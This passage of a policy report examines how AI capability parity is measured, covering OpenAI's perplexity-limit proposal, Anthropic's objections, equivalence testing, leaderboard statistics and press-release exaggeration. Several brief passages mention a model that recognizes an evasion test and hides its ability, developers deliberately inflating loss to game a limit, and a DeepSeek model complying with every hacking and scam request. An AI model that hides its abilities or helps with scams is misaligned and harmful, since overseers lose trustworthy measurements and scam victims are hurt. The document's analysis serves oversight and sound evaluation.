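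Evidence on safeguards is more relevant than capability comparisons to rules on Chinese models inside the United States. The August commentary cites a CAISI test in which one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. That result is a reason to be careful with the model, whatever the size of the capability gap.

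### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use a measure called perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. They would agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how much smarter than people AI may get, with safeguards required before each step up, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

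Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing well on tasks such as solving problems and writing code. Perplexity measures how well the model learned the first stage, using text it has not seen before. For each token, one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

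loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The loss is (0.69 + 2.08)/2, or about 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

OpenAI reports the loss, also called log-perplexity, on a set of its internal source code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, this loss corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7.

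Perplexity has advantages over the usual leaderboards. It requires no voters or choice of exam questions, and developers can't easily train on text that stays private. Pachocki argues that most other methods only harness the intelligence that comes from pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that improvements in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity, while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

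### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan's figures, as given in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, and by Lorica, compare four OpenAI models on a composite capability score:

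| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 are equal by perplexity, although o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 is a worse problem for the proposal because its loss is lower than o3's. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

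OpenAI's own curve has the same feature over a longer period. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss despite being almost three years apart. He concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came after pretraining, but that pretraining has improved a great deal since GPT-5.3. Perplexity would therefore have missed most of the progress before late 2025, but may capture much more of it since GPT-5.3.

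In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier did (95% interval: 35% to 75%). If this carries over to the leading closed models, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, particularly if a limit led companies to put all their effort into the later stages, in which case progress might slow by less than half.

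The third drawback Kaplan sees is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

### Gaming the measure

The remaining drawback on Kaplan's list is that a company could make its loss look worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it gives zero probability to any token containing a Z. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single Z in the test text makes the perplexity infinite.

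An auditor would notice that, but subtler methods would be harder to catch. For example, a developer could train a model to give one token in ten only a tenth of its usual probability. The loss would rise by 0.1 × ln 10, or 0.23, nearly a quarter of GPT-3.5's total. Brief further training might undo the change. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and try to bring out any abilities a company has hidden.

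Honest companies would also have trouble comparing their numbers, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one company's method divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other's into 200, the first model has an average loss per token of 0.8 and the second 1.0. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. Mowshowitz raised the possibility that a change in tokenization between GPT-4 and GPT-4o had affected OpenAI's own curve. Training data also matter, since a model trained on a lot of code like OpenAI's should predict OpenAI's code better. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set for all the companies.

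Pachocki himself acknowledged the problem of comparing companies and the omission of progress outside pretraining. He also noted that loss has no direct connection to tests of particular dangers, and that nobody knows how low it can go. Some of any text is unpredictable, so the floor is above zero. A drop in loss from 0.50 to 0.45 removes half of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.40, but only an eighth if the floor is 0.10. This uncertainty makes it hard to decide where to set a limit.

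Larsen and colleagues add that companies could keep discovering better training methods under a limit. A company that later broke the limit, or a rival that stole the methods, could then catch up very quickly. They still think the proposal would do more good than harm, since an incomplete limit can gain time and companies can improve it later. They would prefer a limit that also restricted research into better pretraining methods.

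Kaplan suggests tracking three things besides loss: how capable models are once training is finished, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures would show the difference between GPT-4o and o3. But they would also have the same problems as benchmarks, because someone has to choose the tests, and a model that recognizes a test of evasion might hide its ability. OpenAI and Anthropic also have a commercial interest in which measure becomes the limit, because the choice could stop one company's next model before the other's. Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify who would decide whether a company had crossed a limit, and Larsen and colleagues' support depends on a reasonable third party making that decision.

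## How claims of equality could be tested and reported better

A developer that wants to relax a safeguard because a rival's model is equally capable should have to show that it is, and so should an analyst who tells clients that two models are equally capable. In most cases so far, the only evidence was a small gap between two scores. Drug regulators use a stricter procedure to decide whether two products are close enough to count as the same, and AI evaluators could use it too.

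### Testing for equality

An ordinary significance test assumes that two models are equal and checks whether the data contradict this. A short test rarely contradicts anything, so passing it means little. An equivalence test assumes that the models differ by some margin or more, and the evaluator has to disprove it. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, explain the usual version, called two one-sided tests. For a margin of 3 percentage points, it works like this:

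1. Before seeing any results, decide that a difference of up to 3 points is too small to matter.
2. Test whether the data rule out a lead of 3 points or more for model A.
3. Test whether the data rule out a lead of 3 points or more for model B.
4. Call the models equal within 3 points only if the data rule out both.

Each test allows a 5% risk of error at one end, so the procedure amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −3 and +3.

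Suppose model A scores 80% and model B scores 79%, each on 500 questions. The standard error of the gap is:

√(0.80 × 0.20/500 + 0.79 × 0.21/500) = 2.55 points

The 90% interval is 1 ± 1.645 × 2.55, or about −3 to +5 points. It includes zero, so the test does not show that the models differ. It also extends beyond +3, so the test does not show that they are equal within 3 points. Five hundred questions are too few to tell either way.

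Showing that two models are equal to within 2 points would take roughly 6,900 questions per model. Even with that many questions, the test would fail to show equality one time in five when the models really were equal.

A large enough test can detect a difference between two scores and still show that they are equal within a chosen margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, tested whether each model's scores in the two languages were within 10 points of each other. Four of the 12 models did detectably better in one language, by at most 4.8 points, but all 12 met the test for equality. A 10-point margin would be too wide for most comparisons of leading models. For example, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were only 7 points apart in CAISI's results on SWE-bench Verified.

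### Comparing models question by question

The calculation above treats the two models' results as unrelated. If both models answered the same 500 questions, a paired analysis is a better test. It counts only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, because the rest don't show which model is stronger.

Suppose A correctly answered 35 questions that B missed, and B correctly answered 30 that A missed. The gap is still 1 point, but their results differed on only 65 questions, or 13%, and the 90% interval narrows to about −1.7 to +3.7. The evaluator can now claim equality within 4 points, but still not within 3.

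If d is the share of questions on which exactly one model is right, and m is the margin (0.02 for 2 points), the number of questions needed is about:

n = 8.56 × d / m²

| Questions that only one model gets right | 90% interval for a 1-point lead, 500 questions | Questions needed to show equality within 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 32% (unrelated mistakes) | −3.2 to +5.2 | Roughly 6,900 |
| 20% | −2.3 to +4.3 | 4,300 |
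| 13% | −1.7 to +3.7 | 2,800 |
| 5% | −0.6 to +2.6 | 1,100 |

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, measured how often two models disagree on a question in 1,707 comparisons between models and compressed copies of them, which take less memory to run. The median was 12% of questions. Rival companies' models probably disagree more often than a model and its own copy, so pairing their answers to the same questions would reduce the number of questions needed by less. Singh also underestimates how many questions are needed. With Singh's numbers, two truly equal models would have about a 60% chance of passing, not the intended 80%.

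Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None set a numerical margin in advance, and none included question-by-question results for the tasks it covered. Five included too little information to be assessed. Singh does not call any of the claims false, since a compressed model can equal the original even if no one has shown that it does.

The audit covered compressed models, but the same problem affects comparisons between rival models. The 0.2-point gap that DeepSeek reported between V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified equals one problem out of 500. Without pairing the models' results on each problem, the 90% interval extends about 4 points on either side, which would support a claim of equality within 5 points but not within 3. DeepSeek and Anthropic could narrow the interval if they both published which problems their models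 solved.

Even a careful interval can be too narrow, because related questions, such as bugs from the same software project, are not independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small, which would make the true errors about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. The usual remedy is to group related questions when calculating the error.

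Scoring choices add further error that confidence intervals do not capture. In a small experiment, Singh kept a model's text the same and changed only the rule for extracting the final answer. The model's score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

Running the statistics costs almost nothing. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) provides a free spreadsheet, Tomek and colleagues offer an online calculator, and *evalci* (2026) is a free programming library for comparing language models. Choosing the margin takes more thought. For generic drugs, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio between the two products must fall between 0.80 and 1.25, but AI has no such convention. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking what the smallest difference is that would change a decision, and the answer will vary with the decision.

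### What a score stands for

Two models can be equal on a test that measures the wrong thing. Researchers call a test's ability to measure what it claims to measure its construct validity. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024:

- 78.2% defined the ability they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.
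- 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured that ability.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

The 16.0% figure damages parity claims the most, because it means most of these benchmarks were published without any way to tell a real gap from noise. The 53.4% figure is probably too high, since it counts a benchmark whose creators only suggested that their design captured what users want.

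The review left out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and a language model did the first screening. Agreement between reviewers who independently assessed the same paper was only moderate, but errors of that size would not raise the 16% figure above half.

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark creators define the ability precisely, test it separately from other skills, choose representative questions, and justify any reuse of old ones. They also advise preparing for leaked answers, using statistics, studying the models' mistakes, and explaining why the test is relevant. For example, they say a set of school mathematics problems is a generally valid test of school mathematics, but weaker evidence of "logical reasoning". Many parity claims similarly treat a narrow result as evidence of a broader ability, as when writers took Kimi K3's lead on web pages as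 a lead in AI.

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, published draft guidance titled *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It describes voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), the draft calls for evaluators to document what they want to measure and whether each benchmark measures it directly or by proxy, report confidence intervals or standard errors, and avoid generalizing beyond a benchmark's scope. An evaluator who followed it would find it hard to justify writing "effectively closed" based on votes on chat answers. But the guidance is for technical staff, and most of the distortions in the cases above came later in the reporting chain.

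A second NIST publication, February's *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (a model's performance on a fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (its performance on all questions of that kind). Running the same 21 programming tasks a thousand times would measure benchmark accuracy very precisely but leave generalized accuracy uncertain, because another 21 tasks might suit a different model. NIST tested 22 models and found that some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Most parity claims are about generalized accuracy, so they need the wider uncertainty interval that goes with it.

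NIST also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question, a distinction that an average score hides. Suppose two models both score 80% on 100 tasks. The first always solves the same 80, while the second has an 80% chance of solving each one. If a company needs each task done correctly five days in a row, the first model will succeed on 80 tasks and the second on about 33 (100 × 0.8⁵). Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) pressed NIST on the reliability of AI agents for similar reasons.

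NAAIMES (2026), an international network on AI measurement, published guidance on automated tests in July. The guidance does not cover safeguard tests or the interpretation of results, so it does not explain how to decide when two scores show equal capability.

### What leaderboards could change

Arena already publishes rank spreads and could easily show them wherever it shows a score. A journalist who saw that the spreads of Claude Opus 4.6 and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview did not overlap would have been less likely to call the models equal.

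But rank spreads don't show how large a gap is, and where many models have similar ratings, a few points can separate third place from tenth. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) argues that one error bar per model generally cannot settle every comparison on a fixed test, because the uncertainty of a gap depends on how often the two models disagree. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing the difference and its standard error for each pair of models.

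Arena has enough data to test for equality. Its runner-up in mid-November had a margin of error of ± 5 points. For two models with margins that size, the 90% margin of error on the gap between their scores would be about 6 points. Arena could mark them as equal within 10 points if the gap was under 4 points, mark other pairs as different, and label the rest as unknown. These labels would not correct for selection, so Arena would still need to disclose private variants.

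Reporting separate scores for each task would make a bigger difference. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted 135,634 Arena votes, cast on 53 models from April to July 2025, into 53 subject categories. About 30% of the prompts concerned software or AI. Rankings in some categories, such as home maintenance, closely matched the overall ranking (rank correlations above 0.93), but the correlation for data processing and analysis was only 0.60. None of Anthropic's eight models made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. A Chinese model, minimax-m1, ranked 19th overall and first in mathematics.

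Jung and colleagues also measured how often voters chose the correct answer. They used two language models to check the answers to mathematical questions and kept the 2,143 cases in which both agreed. In 23% of these, only one of the two answers was correct, and voters picked it 74% of the time. When both answers were correct, voters still chose a winner in 56% of cases. For mathematical questions, a leaderboard should report correctness separately from preference.

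Splitting the votes by category makes each estimate less precise. With 53 categories of equal size, each would have about a fiftieth of the votes and an interval seven times as wide, so ± 5 points would become ± 36. A developer would also have 53 chances to find a category in which its model seems level with the leader.

Jung and colleagues then built a tool that lets users choose and weight the categories themselves. Ten professionals and graduate students each used it in a 45-minute interview to pick one of ten models for a particular job. The results surprised several of them, and some read the prompts and dropped subcategories that had seemed relevant. One ignored a model's 100% win rate because it came from too few votes. The study suggests that people with some experience can use such a tool sensibly. But nobody tested the choices afterwards, so the study doesn't show whether they picked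 better models than they would have with the ordinary leaderboard.

Custom weights are more useful to buyers than to people making public claims. Suppose A beats B in 60% of coding battles and 45% of writing battles. If coding counts for one third and writing for two thirds, the models tie (0.6/3 + 0.45 × 2/3 = 0.5). Anyone who sees the results first can choose weights that produce a tie. A published ranking with custom weights should therefore state the weights and the reason for them, and its publisher should settle them in advance, as CAISI says it did with its tests.

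Buyers may also need to test models on tasks that no leaderboard covers. A law firm that wants a model to extract deadlines from contracts will learn more by testing models on its own files than from any category of Arena votes. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft four-stage method from August for organizations that want to build such tests.

### Press releases and caveats

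Research on health news suggests that exaggeration often starts before journalists write their stories. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examined 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities, along with the journal articles behind them and 668 news stories. A statement counted as exaggerated if it went beyond the journal article.

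| Type of exaggeration | Share of press releases | News stories, after an exaggerated release | News stories, after a release without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause inferred from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans from animal or cell studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Exaggerated press releases weren't clearly more likely to get coverage. Newspapers and websites picked up 59% of the releases with exaggerated advice and 52% of the others. The gap was also 7 points for the other two types of exaggeration, and none of the three gaps was statistically significant. But the confidence interval for advice ran from −6 to +21 points, so the study doesn't rule out a sizeable benefit. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove equality here, just as it doesn't on a leaderboard.

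The same team later studied 534 press releases from scientific journals. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) again found that exaggerated news was more likely when the press release was exaggerated. This time the effect on coverage was inconsistent. Releases with exaggerated advice got less coverage (34% against 53%), and those with exaggerated causal claims got more (66% against 49%).

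Both studies were observational, and some subjects may invite exaggeration from press officers and journalists alike. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) therefore ran a randomized trial, reported in *Claims of causality in health news*. Nine British press offices sent them drafts of 312 releases. The researchers randomly assigned each draft to receive one of four suggested edits: changing the main claim to match the evidence, adding a statement about whether the study could show cause and effect, doing both, or changing an irrelevant word. For most studies, the added statement was a caveat. The offices could reject the suggestions. Coders who did not know which edits had been suggested then read 2,257 resulting news items.

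Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases when the researchers had suggested changes to the main claim and in 52% when they had not, a small but statistically significant effect. Cause-and-effect statements appeared in 15% of news items when the researchers had suggested one and in 10% when they had not, a difference that could be due to chance.

The trial probably understates the effect of careful wording, because many of the drafts were already cautious and the offices accepted only 59% of the suggested statements, which left the groups fairly similar. Adams and colleagues also compared the releases as journalists received them. News stories included a statement about cause and effect in 20% of cases when the release had one, and in under 1% when it didn't. This comparison isn't randomized, but journalists seem unlikely to add a technical caveat that nobody had given them.

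Four out of five news items dropped the caveats. If a second outlet rewrote each story and dropped caveats at the same rate, only 4% of the rewrites would keep any. This is discouraging for AI results, which often pass through several outlets and languages. The wording of the main claim seems to carry over better. News headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the press release's headline did, and 32% of the time when it did not.

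News outlets covered 53% of the releases in the groups with suggested caveats and 56% of the others. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a drop of about 6 points to a rise of about 1. A press officer can reasonably conclude that a caveat is unlikely to reduce coverage much, though it may reduce it slightly.

These studies cover British health research, and AI companies have far more money at stake in their announcements than a university has in a press release. Journalists can also read an AI leaderboard directly. Still, both main patterns appear in the cases above. Stanford HAI's own summary left out the name of the test, as did several later stories, and much of the Llama 4 coverage dropped Meta's word "experimental".

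Press offices should therefore put the limit inside the claim they expect people to quote. "Second place on Arena for an experimental version we are not releasing" is harder to shorten misleadingly than a score with a separate qualifier. Press officers seem willing to change. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) found fewer overstatements after the 2014 study, though other causes may have contributed.

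### A short form for a parity claim

Analysts and policymakers usually receive a claim after several people have shortened it. They can check it by filling in a few items. Caixin Global's headline on the 2026 AI Index, "U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds", gives this result:

| Item | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which versions? | Claude Opus 4.6 and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview |
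| Which task? | Everyday chat, judged by public votes on anonymous answers |
| What gap? | 39 rating points, or an expected 54 to 57 wins in 100 for Claude |
| What margin? | None set |
| What date? | March 2026 |
| What safety evidence? | None from this test |

A headline of the same length could have been "Users Slightly Prefer Top U.S. Chatbot to Chinese Rival, Report Finds". The first paragraph could then continue:

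> In a public vote in March, people preferred Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview about 56% of the time. The vote covered everyday chat and did not test safety or long tasks.

The term "near-parity" should be dropped because Stanford HAI set no margin for it. If Stanford HAI had decided beforehand that winning up to 60% of battles was too small an advantage to matter, the margin would have been 70 points, and the models would have been equal within it. With a margin of 55%, or 35 points, the result would have been inconclusive, because the 90% interval for the gap runs from about 32 to 46 points. Either margin is defensible for chat, so it has to be chosen before the result is known.

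A claim that two models are equal should state what safety results exist for both, even if the answer is "none." That is often the only answer available, since SemiAnalysis found published safety results for few Chinese releases. A writer who has to state it is less likely to recommend one model as a replacement for the other. If there are results, they should cover the same versions of the models and the risk that matters for the decision. For example, a refusal rate is weak evidence of whether an agent will delete another team's files.

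For rules that depend on comparing models, the burden of proof matters most. The EU's Code of Practice can exempt a developer from outside evaluation if its new model scores no higher than a reference model, so the developer benefits from a small test that may miss a real difference. In the earlier 40-task example, a model whose true success rate was 10 points higher than the reference model's still scored no higher about one time in five.

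An equivalence test would reverse the incentive. Suppose the regulator required the developer to rule out an increase of 10 points or more. Only an increase in danger matters here, so one of the two one-sided tests is enough. The same model would pass about one time in twenty. With only 40 tasks, even a model exactly as safe as the reference would usually fail, so its developer would have a good reason to run a larger test. The regulator should set the margin, here 10 points, because the developer benefits from a wide one.

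### Speed, cost and secrecy

An evaluator can publish a first result with its interval, which takes minutes to calculate, and say that it is too early to call the models equal. The usual objection to more thorough testing is that it takes too long, and nobody could write thousands of new questions in the hours it took investors to react to Kimi K3. An analyst who can't wait can still act on the first estimate, knowing how uncertain it is.

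Running the questions is fairly cheap. At the prices in the Ruby on Rails test, 6,900 runs would cost about $8,200 with Claude Fable 5.1 and $13,100 with Claude Opus 5. Writing 6,900 different programming tasks would cost far more, and repeating the same 21 tasks would not be a substitute. The number of questions needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so showing equality within 5 points takes about 1,100 questions instead of 6,900. For many purchases, 5 points would be close enough.

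Held-out tests are particularly expensive because evaluators have to keep replacing questions that leak. A public body can spread that cost by testing many companies' models on the same private questions. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a programme, launched in July 2026, that tests models on data they have not seen. Participation is voluntary, and testing starts with models that handle both images and text, so the programme won't settle most current claims of equal capability soon.

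Secrecy is a harder problem, because outsiders cannot check an unpublished test for flaws like those in SWE-bench Verified. To reduce this problem, an evaluator can publish each model's result on every question, identifying the questions only by code number, so that others can repeat the paired analysis without seeing them. It can also release old questions when it replaces them, so that outsiders can check them for flaws. While a test is in use, though, readers have to trust the evaluator or an independent inspector.

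Finally, many readers want one number, and reports can give them one if it means something specific. "About 56 wins in 100" is still short and is much harder to misread than "2.7%". A single number for overall ability is harder to give, because it depends on how someone chooses to weight hacking, mathematics and chat. A caveat may not put readers off. Adams and colleagues cite research in which caveats made scientists seem less confident but did not make readers less interested.
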